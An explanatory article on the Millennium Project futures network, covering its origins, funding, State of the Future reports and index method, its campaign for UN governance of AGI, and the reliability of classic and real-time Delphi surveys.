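# The Millennium Project: Futures Research and the Campaign for International Governance of Artificial General Intelligence

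## What is the Millennium Project?

The Millennium Project is a non-profit futures research network with a coordinating office in Washington, D.C. It gathers expert judgments from around the world on long-term problems such as water, energy, organised crime and new technology, and publishes them in special studies and in its best-known series, the State of the Future reports. Since the early 2020s it has also studied how the world might govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it campaigns for a United Nations convention and agency to govern it. It is sometimes confused with the UN Millennium Project, a separate, now-closed body that Secretary-General Kofi Annan commissioned in 2002 to plan how countries could reach the Millennium Development Goals.

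The Millennium Project comes from futures research, or foresight, which is the structured study of several possible futures. Practitioners aim more to inform decisions than to predict one outcome. When the project took up AGI, researchers who study existential risks, which are events that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects, had already worked on the subject for years.

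The Millennium Project sorts AI into three classes. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) performs particular tasks. The Project's 2023 press release *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that handles new situations at least as well as people do, though researchers dispute where AGI begins. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would go beyond human abilities altogether.

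### Origins

By its own account, the Millennium Project began in 1991 with a pre-feasibility study under the American Council for the United Nations University, a US association that supports the University. The UN University, based in Tokyo, is the UN's research and training body. The University, the Smithsonian Institution in Washington and a consulting firm called the Futures Group then worked together for three years on a full feasibility study.

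According to The Millennium Project's history page, each phase had a different funder. The US Environmental Protection Agency funded the first (1992–93), in which the organisers looked for futurists to connect and tested their design on population and environmental questions. The UN Development Programme funded the second, which produced reports on research methods and on long-range issues for Africa. UNESCO funded the last, and the University's economics institute in Helsinki issued the final report in 1995. More than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part.

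Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon wrote that report and founded the Project the following year. Glenn, born in 1945, had invented the futures wheel in 1972, a brainstorming diagram with an event at the centre and its consequences in rings around it. He also directed the American Council from 1988 to 2007, so for its first eleven years the Project was part of an association that he ran. Times Higher Education (2005) still sent readers who wanted to answer the Project's survey to the American Council's website. Gordon had founded the Futures Group and was the more technical of the two. In the Project's handbook of methods, he wrote the chapter on the real-time Delphi, the online expert survey that the Project later used for AGI.

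In 2007 the Project moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations, and in 2009 it registered in Washington as an independent charity. Both of its hosts were civil-society associations that support the UN or its university, so the Project was never a UN organ, although it developed among people who knew the UN well. That background helps explain why Glenn looked to the General Assembly for governance of AGI.

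The Millennium Project published a tribute to Gordon in its July–August 2025 newsletter. Glenn is still chief executive and lead author of the State of the Future reports. He also chaired the expert panel on AGI that a group of former General Assembly presidents convened. Much of what outsiders take to be the position of a worldwide network is therefore the work of Glenn and a few close colleagues.

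### How a Node works

The network consists of Nodes, which are groups of people and institutions that recruit participants and carry out work for the Project. Most Nodes are national or regional, but a few cover a subject instead of a place. The Millennium Project's *Memorandum of Understanding*, which grew out of a 1996 planning meeting, lets these groups form themselves and choose their own chairs. The Project then recognises them.

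When the coordinating office begins a survey, each Node chooses a panel for its area. The memorandum suggests, for example, three people for each field the Project covers, and asks for people with extensive knowledge who can add fresh thinking. The Node translates the questionnaire if there is money to do so. It then distributes the questions, collects the answers, translates them into English and sends them to the coordinating office before the deadline. Nodes also interview political and business leaders in their area and run their own studies, whose results they share with the rest of the network. They can earn royalties on translations of the State of the Future, and the coordinating office keeps about 10% of any grant or contract that a Node wins.

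The Project's surveys do not use random samples, because each Node's chair invites people he or she knows or can find. A chair with contacts in government ministries but none in AI laboratories will assemble a panel that reflects those contacts. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, for which variety matters more than proportion, but it is a weakness when someone quotes a percentage from such a panel as the opinion of experts in general.

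The people who send the invitations are mostly academics and foresight consultants. *SFF Org funding long form*, a grant application that Glenn (2021) posted on the Project's website, lists the planning committee, most of whose members chair or co-chair Nodes. The committee consists mainly of professors and heads of futures institutes, but it also has members from the Dubai police, the Kuwait Oil Company, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and UNESCO. Paul Werbos, a pioneer of neural networks, is one of the very few members an AI researcher would recognise.

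Helsinki has one of the better-established Nodes. Finland Futures Academy, at the University of Turku, reports in *The Millennium Project and Helsinki Node* that it coordinates a group that dates from 2001 and that in 2026 had a chair and six co-chairs, most of them from the university or the Finnish Society for Futures Studies. Other Nodes do much less. The Millennium Project uses the labels "active", "in transition" and "dormant" in its directory, which makes the headline totals hard to interpret. The Millennium Project (2015) counted 56 Nodes. Glenn's application gave 67 in one paragraph and 65 in another, and The Millennium Project's donation page gives 73. The figure of 4,500 participants that often appears beside these totals includes everyone who has contributed since the 1990s.

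Not all the Nodes work on AGI. According to The Millennium Project's (2025) list of Node initiatives for 2025, the Bulgarian chair, Mariana Todorova, planned an AGI scenario and work on AI in military decisions, and the Finnish Node planned to work with legislatures on national AGI governance. The French Node, however, planned tools to interest young people in foresight. The memorandum makes each Node responsible for keeping its research apolitical, which is compatible with working with legislatures only if "apolitical" means something like non-partisan.

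### Size and money

The Millennium Project's reported income is very small for a network of its reach. Cause IQ's *Millennium Project Corporation*, a digest of American tax filings, puts total revenue for 2019 at $24,880. Nearly all of it was payment for services, and grants and contributions came to $337. For 2021 to 2023, the Project filed only the e-Postcard, a short form without accounts that US tax rules reserve for charities with average receipts of no more than $50,000 a year over three years. If the Project filed correctly, the corporation took in at most about $150,000 over those three years, when it carried out Phase 1 of its AGI study and began Phase 2. These figures would not include money that a sponsor paid directly to a Node or a person. Charity Navigator's *Millennium Project Corporation* gives no star rating because the evaluator has not received the data it needs.

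Glenn wrote in his 2021 application that the Project's annual budget had ranged from nearly $1 million down to $50,000. The low came the year before, when all staff were volunteers and the largest cost was web hosting for the Project's online information system. The Millennium Project's *Current and Previous Sponsors* also shows a decline in funding. The US Army's environmental policy institute paid from 1996 to 2011, Deloitte & Touche from 1998 to 2009 and the Rockefeller Foundation in several years around 2010. General Motors, Shell, Monsanto, the World Bank and government bodies in South Korea, Kuwait and Azerbaijan are also listed. Only three dated entries are from after 2017: Ernst & Young in 2021, the Future of Life Institute in 2022 and the Dubai Future Foundation from 2023 to 2027. The Project also receives help in kind, such as website hosting from a Polish foresight firm and meeting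 rooms from the Smithsonian.

The project's audience is modest too. The Millennium Project (2025) reported about 2,800 registered users for its newsletter and 7,791 followers on one of its social media accounts.

The two newest sponsors came in through the AGI study. On its page about the study, The Millennium Project (2021) credits the Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute with funding Phase 1, the collection of expert views that it published in 2023. The Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so an organization that already wanted regulation helped pay for a study of how to regulate AGI. This may not have biased the results, but it should be reported alongside them. The Foundation is an arm of the Dubai government. The Millennium Project's *Recent Accomplishments* (2023), a set of slides for a planning meeting on the Foundation's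 premises, mentions a five-year cooperative agreement between the Project and the Foundation. The sponsor list gives years but not amounts, so the size of either contribution is unknown.

Glenn had hoped for much more. In April 2021 he applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other donors, for $1,076,250 over two years. This comprised $875,000 in direct costs plus 23% overhead. The largest item, $380,000, was for 40 Nodes to recruit survey panels, translate the questionnaires and reports, and print and publicise the results. Writing the first drafts of fifteen scenarios would have cost $135,000.

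The application seems to have failed. The Project is not among the grants listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) or *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). Any evaluator in the first round could keep a grant off the public list, so absence is not quite proof, but the e-Postcard filings rule out a grant of anything like this size. The Fund did support research on catastrophe, recommending $145,000 for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and $48,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in the first round.

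Four years later, however, the Project received $15,950 for general support, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). This was the smallest sum in a table of recommendations totaling $34.33 million.

### How AGI came onto the agenda

The Project came to AGI through a study of the future of work and technology, for which it ran nine real-time Delphi surveys between 2015 and 2017. About thirty national workshops followed, then a 2019 book of scenarios for 2050. Two Finnish members, Osmo Kuusi and Sirkka Heinonen, later reviewed those scenarios as accounts of the transition from narrow to general AI.

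By April 2021, Glenn had submitted an application for a seven-step study of how to govern the transition from ANI to AGI. The team would review the literature, interview 25 experts, and put unresolved questions to a real-time Delphi with 300 to 500 invited participants. It would then write three scenarios for each governance model that emerged: one of mixed success, one in which people lose control, and one in which the model plausibly works. Five models would require fifteen scenarios. A steering committee and participants in a second Delphi would test the scenarios before the team recommended anything. The committee included Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer, and Irakli Beridze, who headed a UN centre on AI and robotics.

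The application listed eight possible models, starting with bodies that have enforcement powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Telecommunication Union or the World Trade Organization. The others included a scientific panel like the one on climate change, combined with treaties; product standards that work through international purchasing; and a "TransInstitution", the Project's word for a body run jointly by governments, companies, universities, civil society and international organisations. The agency that the Project now campaigns for was then one of several candidates. The draft interview questions covered how to prevent an arms race, how to enforce audits of algorithms, how to keep AGI from criminals and whether it should have rights, but not whether AGI needed international governance at all.

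In the same form, Glenn had to name the Project's greatest contributions to reducing existential risk. He listed three: work on environmental security for the US Army, which he credited with helping to put climate change on the security agenda; scenarios about lone individuals with weapons of mass destruction; and the climate strategies in the State of the Future reports. AI came up only as further evidence, in a link to what he called initial work. In 2021, then, the Project had long experience of running international surveys but hardly any record in AI. Its wish for a new UN body extended beyond AI. Within a week of the application, it posted a proposal for a UN Office of Strategic Threats, which would watch for long-term dangers of every kind. The proposal's first examples were falling supplies of fresh water, the concentration of wealth and ethnic violence.

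In 2022 the Project entered a competition that brought it into contact with people who had thought about AGI for longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* explains that teams designed a plausible and attractive future with strong AI, for prizes totalling up to $100,000. According to The Millennium Project's *2045 World Build Contest* (2022), each team had to produce a timeline from 2022 to 2045, sketches of daily life in 2045, answers to 13 questions and a work of art or media. Glenn and Gordon were both on the Project's team. Twenty of the 144 completed entries became finalists, and The Millennium Project (2022) announced that its own shared fourth place. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that second prize went to a joint team from two Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute became a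 sponsor of the Project in the same year. It is unclear whether the contest led to the grant, but with money from the Institute and Dubai, the Project could begin the study it had planned in 2021, though on a much smaller budget.

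## What do the State of the Future reports contain, and how have they been judged?

For two decades before the Project studied AGI, its main product was the State of the Future. The Millennium Project's *Publications* lists an edition for every year from 1997 to 2012 and three more up to 2017. The next, State of the Future 20.0, appeared in September 2024. Most of the older editions were a short printed book with a CD-ROM of the research behind it. The material on the CD-ROM grew from about 1,500 pages in 2001 to more than 10,000 in 2012.

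*State of the Future version 20.0* runs to 500 pages. It opens with an executive summary and a chapter on the 15 Global Challenges, a list of long-term problems that The Millennium Project has updated since the 1990s. The second part presents the State of the Future Index, which combines 29 statistics into one curve. The other five parts are special studies. One contains the Project's research on AGI, and another imagines a day in 2045 in a world that AGI has improved. The rest cover the UN Secretary-General's proposals for foresight at the UN, an annual 24-hour public conversation called World Futures Day, and robots in 2050.

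In its executive summary, The Millennium Project's *State of the Future 20.0* uses the index to conclude that humanity "is winning more than it is losing", although the losses could be very serious. It reports that people are healthier, richer and better educated, but at the expense of the environment and with extreme concentrations of wealth. It also warns that AGI could arrive within the decade and that unregulated AGIs could give rise to a superintelligence beyond human control, though this warning is not based on the index.

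### The 15 Global Challenges

The Challenges are open questions, such as how everyone can have clean water without conflict, or how to stop organised crime from becoming more powerful. According to the Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges History*, the Project used a literature review, interviews and several rounds of expert survey in 1996–97 to collect the most important issues facing humanity. This produced 182 developments, which the team condensed into 15 issues. A year later it did the same for opportunities, condensing 180 developments into 15. The planning committee then had the two lists merged into 15 Challenges with 213 suggested actions. The Project calls the repeated total of 15 a coincidence, but using 15 headings the first time may well have led the team to use 15 again. The way the team condensed the material probably shaped the list as much as the surveys did.

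Each Challenge has an overview, regional notes and a list of actions. From 2012 the Project kept them on an online system, where a standing review panel looked after each one. After 2017, software changes and hosting problems put the system out of use, and the Project has not had the money to replace it. According to the Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges*, the team now draws on its own earlier studies, sends drafts to more than 30 experts, asks Node chairs for regional corrections, adds data from over 50 interns and refines the text with AI tools. With only about two experts per Challenge, the quality of a chapter must depend heavily on the core team.

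AI is a small part of this framework. In 2015, Challenge 6 was how the convergence of information and communications technologies could work for everyone. The current wording adds artificial intelligence, big data and cloud computing. The Project considers all fifteen Challenges equally important, comparing them to the organs of a body, so the list doesn't help governments decide what to do first.

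The Project prepared a special report on the Challenges under a contract with the State of the World Forum, and the report went to the governments of all countries before the UN Millennium Summit of 2000. The Project claims at most an indirect connection between its list and the development goals that the UN later adopted.

### How the index works

Gordon developed the State of the Future Index in 2000–01 to show whether the overall outlook was getting better or worse. The calculation has five steps.

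The Project first chooses the variables. Instituto de Globalización y Prospectiva's *The world is improving better than most pessimists* (2012), a reprint of text from that year's edition, explains that an international panel selected over a hundred indicators for the 15 Challenges, and that the team kept the 28 with at least twenty years of reliable data. This rule is reasonable for statistics but awkward for a report about the future, because new dangers have no twenty-year record. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* lists the 29 variables in the current version, which include income, literacy, forest area, terrorism and internet use. None of them measures AI, nuclear arsenals or engineered pathogens, so the index could keep rising right up to a catastrophe.

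The second step is to project each variable about ten years ahead by fitting a curve to its past values. The rule of thumb is to use two years of history for every year of forecast. The curve does not account for new developments, so in some editions the Project has added Trend Impact Analysis. Experts name future events that could change the trend and estimate each event's likelihood and the size of its effect. A computer simulation then turns these judgments into a range of forecasts.

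Next, a panel sets the scale for each variable by estimating the best and worst values it could plausibly reach in ten years. If the historical data or the fitted curve goes beyond that range, the more extreme value replaces the panel's estimate. The panel also weights each variable by importance in a real-time Delphi.

Finally, the team adds everything up. Gordon, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *Producing state of the future indexes using the international futures model*, set out the arithmetic. If x is the value of a variable in year t, and w is its weight, then

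S(t) = sum over all variables of w × (x(t) − worst) / (best − worst)

SOFI(t) = S(t) / S(reference year)

The fraction is 0 when a variable is at its worst value and 1 when it is at its best. It also works for variables that should fall, such as infant mortality, because the top and bottom of the fraction are then both negative. Gordon and his co-authors call S the "systemic" index. Dividing by the reference year's total sets that year to 1, so 1.10 means the weighted total is 10% higher than in that year.

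Here is an example with three invented variables.

| Variable | Worst | Best | Today | In ten years | Scaled, today | Scaled, in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult literacy (%) | 80 | 100 | 86 | 92 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Forest (% of land) | 28 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Armed conflicts | 60 | 20 | 40 | 44 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the experts give literacy a weight of 8, and forest and conflicts 6 each, the total is 2.4 + 4.5 + 3.0 = 9.9 today and 4.8 + 3.0 + 2.4 = 10.2 in ten years. The index is 10.2 / 9.9 = 1.03, so the future looks slightly better. If forest gets the 8 and literacy the 6, the same forecasts produce a total that falls from 10.8 to 10.0, and the index of 0.93 indicates decline instead of progress.

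The choice of best and worst values can change the index as much as the choice of weights, though this is harder to notice. If the first set of weights stays the same but the panel decides that literacy could plausibly have fallen as low as 60%, the expected gain in literacy covers a smaller part of the scale. The wider range works like a lower weight for literacy, and the index again comes out at 0.93.

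In the version that Gordon and colleagues built into a computer model of 183 countries, the weights ranged from 5.97 for HIV infection to 8.63 for research spending, so the 8 and 6 in the example are realistic. But most of the twenty weights were close together. Carbon emissions carried about 5% of the total, the same share they would have had under equal weighting. Because the weights vary so little, the choice of variables probably affects the result more. The current index includes life expectancy, infant mortality, undernourishment, health spending and the number of physicians as separate variables, although they tend to improve together as countries grow richer, while it has one variable for greenhouse gas concentration and two for energy use.

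Dividing by a reference year also affects comparisons between countries. A country that starts near the bottom of the scale has more room to grow, and Nigeria had the highest projected index in the model. Zambia's index for 2020 was 1.153 and Vietnam's was 1.061, even though Vietnam had the higher systemic score throughout. The national indexes also rely heavily on estimated data. When the Project examined 24 variables for 30 countries, only 57% of the data points existed. It filled the gaps by interpolation, curve fitting, regression and borrowing patterns from similar countries.

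The latest index runs to 2035. The Millennium Project's web page shows the result as a rising curve but gives no index values in the text. A comparison with the previous version, which used data from before COVID-19, shows that the pandemic noticeably lowered the outlook. The team also tested what would happen if carbon dioxide emissions fell until 2035 as fast as they had risen over the previous period of the same length, and the forecast improved considerably. This kind of test is the most useful thing the index offers, because it changes only one trend and keeps the variables and weights the same.

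For an earlier edition, Calof and Smith (2018), in *State of the future V19 and the global futures system*, quote a rate of improvement of 1.14% for the coming decade, against 3.14% for 1990 to 2017. The Project attributed the slowdown mostly to the weak recovery from the 2008 financial crisis and said the index would look considerably better if terrorism could be contained, so a single erratic variable had a large effect on the projection.

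### What reviewers made of the reports

The journal *Foresight* has published both warm and hostile reviews of the series. Halal (2013), in *2012 State of the Future*, described that year's edition as a "veritable encyclopedia of sound foresight" and its analysis as prescient. He valued it mainly because hardly anyone else attempted what he called strategic planning for the planet. He also disclosed that he had taken part in the Project since its founding. The Project later printed his praise among the endorsements for its next two editions, on a page that does not mention his involvement.

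Calof and Smith had better methodological reasons for their praise. They liked the combination of surveys, scenarios, workshops and interviews, the participation of 63 Nodes, and the actions that accompany each Challenge, and they planned to send their students and clients to the Project's website. But they opened with a list of endorsers, including former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, and treated it as evidence of impact. Praise from prominent people doesn't show that the report changed anyone's decisions. Neither review compared any earlier forecasts with what actually happened.

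Denis Loveridge, a foresight researcher at the University of Manchester who had spent 44 years in industry, was much less impressed. Loveridge (2012), in *State of the Future*, objected that the report treats the Challenges in separate "silos" while emphasizing that they are interdependent. He thought it was wrong to present the Challenges as problems with solutions, because they are situations that keep changing. He also noted that the report relied heavily on websites and press articles and cited few peer-reviewed papers, and he recommended that researchers verify its numbers before using them.

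This last piece of advice was sound. Even Halal had called the need for editors to check so much material "awesome", and the launch slides for the *2015-16 State of the Future*, three editions later, give inconsistent figures for life expectancy. One line puts the rise over the previous twenty years at ten years, but a later table gives 66.4 years for 1995 and 71.5 for 2015, a rise of about five.

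Loveridge criticized the index most harshly. The panel chooses weights on a scale from 1 to 10, and he found it "a little ambitious" to report the results to two decimal places. He also argued that opinions about each component probably have long tails, meaning unlikely but extreme possibilities, and that these will eventually cause policies to fail with little warning from the index. This seems his most serious criticism, because averages of expected trends are a poor guide to disasters, which the Project says it most wants to prevent.

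In its current description of the index, the Millennium Project concedes much of this, although it does not mention Loveridge. It warns readers not to mistake the graph's precision for accuracy, and accepts that progress in one area can hide losses in another. Gordon and his co-authors had already described a partial remedy, which the Project tried in 2007. It used separate sub-indexes for security, health, wealth and three other areas, so that gains in literacy would not offset increases in war. The 2035 index still combines everything into one curve, but the full report also graphs each variable separately.

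### Have the forecasts come true?

Futurists sometimes assess their own forecasts. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article in *World Future Review*, assesses whether each of a set of forecasts for 2025 is on track. The Project's comparison of its 2030 and 2035 indexes instead sets one forecast against another. The Project also cautions against comparing the index with older versions because some variables have changed.

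The individual variables are easier to check. The 2015 slides contain projections for 2025, and the executive summary of edition 20.0 has comparable figures for three of them.

| Variable | Value for 2015 | Projection for 2025 | Figure reported in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 71.5 | 73.5 | a little over 73 |
| Adult literacy (%) | 86.1 | 90.8 | 88 |
| Internet users (% of people) | 45.7 | 90.1 | roughly 67 |

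The figure for internet use comes from the Millennium Project's count of nearly 5.5 billion people with access, out of just over 8 billion. The projection for life expectancy was about right, literacy had risen less than half as far as projected with a year to go, and the projection for internet use was far off. Fitted curves work well for slow, steady trends and badly for fast ones that are about to level off, which would explain these results. Terrorism is probably another trend that the curves projected badly. The slides projected a rise from 11,792 incidents in 2015 to 30,367 in 2025, but according to the 2024 summary, deaths from terrorism in 2023 were 23% below their 2015 peak. Deaths and incidents are different measures, but the surge that the curve extended had clearly ended. Three or four variables out of 28 are too few to score the projections, but the Project could calculate a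 proper score from its own files in a few days.

Its statements about AI are harder to grade because most of them come from scenarios. The main source is The Millennium Project's *Work/Technology 2050* (2019), the draft report of the study that led the Project to work on AGI. Over 450 people from more than 50 countries took part. The study used four of its nine surveys to build three scenarios and the other five to assess actions that national workshops had suggested. In the first scenario, 1 billion of the world's 6 billion workers are unemployed or between jobs. In the second, political deadlock leaves 2 billion unemployed or between jobs and another 2 billion in informal work. In the third, people no longer need jobs to live.

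By 2019, before its campaign for international governance of AGI, the Project had already imagined two forms of international technology governance in these scenarios. In the first, an international science and technology organisation works as an open online information system "instead of a new international bureaucracy". In the second, the same organisation has regulatory power in concert with the UN Security Council, but cyber warfare makes its systems useless.

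The study's clearest forecast was about jobs. In 2015 the Project asked its panel what share of the world could be unemployed in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050. Daheim and Wintermann's *2050* reports average answers of 11%, 16%, 20% and 24%. In 2020, the first date that could be checked, world unemployment stayed well below 11% despite the pandemic. Daheim and Wintermann note that respondents who knew more about AI expected more unemployment, but this group's average of 14% for 2020 was less accurate than the full panel's.

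The wording of the question partly excuses the panel. Extrapolations' *Unemployment Rates to 2050* records that it asked what "could" happen if social, political and economic systems stayed the same while technology accelerated. That condition matters a great deal for 2050 but much less for a date five years away. The panel also had few specialists. Of about 300 respondents, who could choose several occupations, 153 called themselves futurists and 27 worked in AI or related computing. The curve for the index, in the same edition, gave a very different figure for world unemployment in 2025, 6.2%.

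The Project's later summaries leaned towards the higher unemployment estimates. According to the 2019 draft, "a growing body of artificial intelligence experts" believes that half the world could be unemployed by 2050 if systems stay the same. That is twice the average estimate from the Project's own panel.

The Project tended to expect advances in AI too late. One of the 2015 slides describes AI that can write and improve its own code, and gives the start date as "2050?". The question mark shows that the date was a guess, but the Project regarded this development as the turning point. Some members of the 2015 panel also doubted that self-learning AI would appear before 2050. By 2024 the Project was listing code generation among the abilities of ordinary AI tools, and AI developers now use such tools, under human direction, to build their next models.

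The 2019 scenarios were more accurate. In the first, narrow AI becomes widespread around 2025, which is close to what happened if one counts chatbots as narrow AI, as the Project does. Two of the scenarios place the arrival of AGI in the 2030s. Since they disagree about almost everything else, the shared date seems to reflect what the team itself expected at the time. Five years later, in edition 20.0, the Project wrote that AGI could come before 2030, citing the views of AGI experts.

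## How does a real-time Delphi work, and how reliable is it?

The Project used Delphi surveys to weight its index, to study the future of work and, in 2023, to study AGI. In a Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The Project now uses the real-time Delphi, which has no rounds. Participants can return to revise their answers as often as they like until a deadline. Most experiments on whether a Delphi works tested the older version with rounds.

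### The classic Delphi

RAND, a research institute that then worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s. Its analysts had to advise on matters with little data, such as the military uses of future technology, and they did not trust committees to make up for this. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, explains that the loudest person in a meeting may prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and that people dislike giving up an opinion in front of their peers. One early RAND project looked for the best way to combine horse-racing tipsters' forecasts, which anyone could check within a day.

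According to Dalkey (1969), the defining step came in 1953, when Norman Dalkey and his colleague Olaf Helmer began to report a group's answers back to its members and ask them again. Dalkey's RAND memorandum, *The Delphi Method*, which has the same title as Gordon's chapter, names three features of the method: anonymous answers, controlled feedback between rounds, and a group result that is a statistic, usually the median (the middle answer when all are put in order). Members don't have to agree on a common position. Steiner (2026), in a recent introduction, still describes the method in much the same terms.

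Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) made Delphi famous. Gordon, then a consultant to RAND, and Helmer asked six panels about the next fifty years of science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part. On average, 14.5 people per panel returned each questionnaire.

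Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. In the first, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel an open question about which inventions were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. They reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second, panelists gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. From these probabilities, the researchers calculated the year by which each panelist thought the item had an even chance of having arrived. They summarised these years by the median and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers.

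In the third questionnaire, they announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections. Of the other 39 they picked 17 to pursue, and asked anyone whose date lay outside the majority's range to explain why. The last questionnaire gave the majority's view next to the minority's reasons and asked for dates once more. Two of the items developed like this, with the quartiles in brackets:

| Item | Second questionnaire | Third | Fourth |
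|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The forecast for drugs moved 67 years in two steps, but the researchers reworded the item each time, so part of the change came from asking a different question. They could only guess how large that part was. Across the repeated questions, the distance between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of what it had been.

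A Delphi also needs a rule for when to stop. Gordon and Helmer used a fixed number of questionnaires, and dropped an item earlier if they judged the agreement good enough. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, recommends stopping when the spread of answers has fallen to a satisfactory level, usually after two or three rounds, because more people drop out as the rounds go on. The organiser decides what counts as satisfactory, and also chooses which items go forward and how to summarise the reasons.

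Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that panel members came and went, that many questions were ambiguous, and that they should have pressed harder for the reasons behind minority opinions. Looking back at the forecasts later, Gordon counted oral contraceptives, organ transplants, automatic translation and central data banks among the hits, and fusion power, limited weather control and a human landing on Mars among the misses. This is only a rough tally, because he doesn't compare the predicted dates with the actual ones, and some of the hits were easy, such as oral contraceptives, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960.

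### The real-time version

Gordon estimated that a three-round Delphi takes at least three to four months. *RT Delphi* (Gordon and Pease, 2006) proposed saving most of that time by abolishing the rounds. The Project was one of the method's first users. *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) reported that a survey for the Project's energy scenarios produced information as rich as the slower method would have, although this was the inventor's own assessment.

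In the real-time Delphi described in Gordon's handbook chapter, a participant opens the questionnaire in a web browser, types in an answer with the reasons for it, and submits the form. The server then recalculates the group's average and displays it with the reasons everyone else has given. A participant who returns a minute or a day later sees their earlier answers next to the latest group figures and can still change any answer. Some versions also show how the answers are spread. In one example from the chapter, 60 people had given answers between 10 and 100, and the display showed an average of 46.58, a standard deviation of 21.5, and the number of answers in each fifth of the range, from 14 in the lowest to 2 in the highest.

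Real-time Delphi systems differ in what participants see before they answer. *Real-Time Delphi*, a short guide from the German futures institute IZT, describes a version in which everyone can read the others' assessments from the beginning. For the medical study reported in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (2023), Quirke, Battin and colleagues built one that hides the group's ratings of an item until the participant has rated it. The second design is clearly better for learning what people thought before they saw the group's ratings. The Millennium Project has moved from Gordon's original website to a platform by the foresight firm 4CF. The Project explains that participants see their own answers alongside the group's each time they return.

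Designs also vary in which participants are asked for reasons. Gordon asks everyone in his online form. In the paper version, researchers usually ask only people with extreme answers, often those outside the quartiles, and software can apply the same rule. Writing reasons takes effort, and Gordon concedes that people without strong opinions may prefer to move towards the group, so asking for reasons can produce agreement without persuading anyone.

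In an invented example, five experts, A to E, estimate the percentage chance that a fusion plant will be selling electricity by 2045.

| What happens | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A answers 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B answers 30 | 25 | 25 |
| C answers 40 | 30 | 30 |
| D answers 80 | 42.5 | 35 |
| E answers 90 | 52 | 40 |
| A returns, reads D's reasons and moves to 35 | 55 | 40 |
| E returns, sees the average of 55 and moves to 60 | 49 | 40 |

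The two revisions cut the gap between the highest and lowest answers from 70 points to 50, so the panel looks more united. The average rises and then falls, while the median stays at 40 because neither A nor E crossed it. If E had come down to 35, the median would have fallen to 35. Gordon recommends reporting results with the median, since a single extreme answer can shift the average a lot, but in the real-time version he describes, the server shows panelists the average.

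A changed their answer because of an argument and E because of a number, but both revisions count the same in the group figures. The order of arrival matters too. If the five had given the same answers in reverse order, the average would still have reached 52, but C would have seen an average of 85 instead of 25. An unsure person in C's position might well have answered differently.

### What the experiments found

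Dalkey ran the best-known early tests at RAND in 1968. He paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts from almanacs that they were unlikely to know, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The groups had between 11 and 30 members. After members saw the median and quartiles of the first-round answers and answered again, the group's median was more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and unchanged on 80. The feedback seems to have caused the improvement, because groups that answered again without it did not improve. One did better on nine questions and worse on nine, and another did better on four and worse on seven.

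Dalkey also found out roughly why it worked. People who stuck to their first answers were, on average, closer to the truth than people who changed them, so when the less accurate members moved towards the middle, the group's result moved towards the truth. But how far a person moved depended much more on their answer's distance from the median than on its distance from the truth.

In the first round, a narrow spread of answers was a fairly good sign that the group was close to the truth. After feedback, the spread narrowed more than the error did, so the same amount of agreement was a weaker sign of accuracy. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. Readers of a Delphi report should therefore want to see the first answers as well as the final ones.

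In an experiment by Dalkey, exchanging reasons, which the Project values, did not make estimates more accurate. Members of one group wrote down reasons for outlying answers and received his summary of them, while a control group saw only numbers. The experiment was small, though, and students guessing at almanac facts have few good reasons to offer each other. Experts who know of different evidence might gain more, and Dalkey noted that he had not tested the effect of feeding back hard information.

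He also tried to pick out a better subgroup by asking people how confident or competent they were, but those who rated themselves highest did no better than the whole group. This fits the Project's 2015 unemployment survey, in which respondents who knew more about AI gave forecasts further from the actual 2020 figure, though that is only one question.

The harshest criticism also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by the professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He objected that researchers chose their "experts" unsystematically, that laypeople often gave much the same answers, that vague questions led to ambiguous results, and that apparent consensus came from group suggestion. Most importantly, hardly anyone checked the answers against the facts. He advised companies and governments to drop the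 method until somebody had validated it.

Much of Sackman's criticism fairly describes how people used Delphi, and it applies to a good deal of later work. But it goes too far as a judgment of Delphi's accuracy, because he argued from the design of the studies and did not systematically compare Delphi with rival forecasting methods. He accepted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable.

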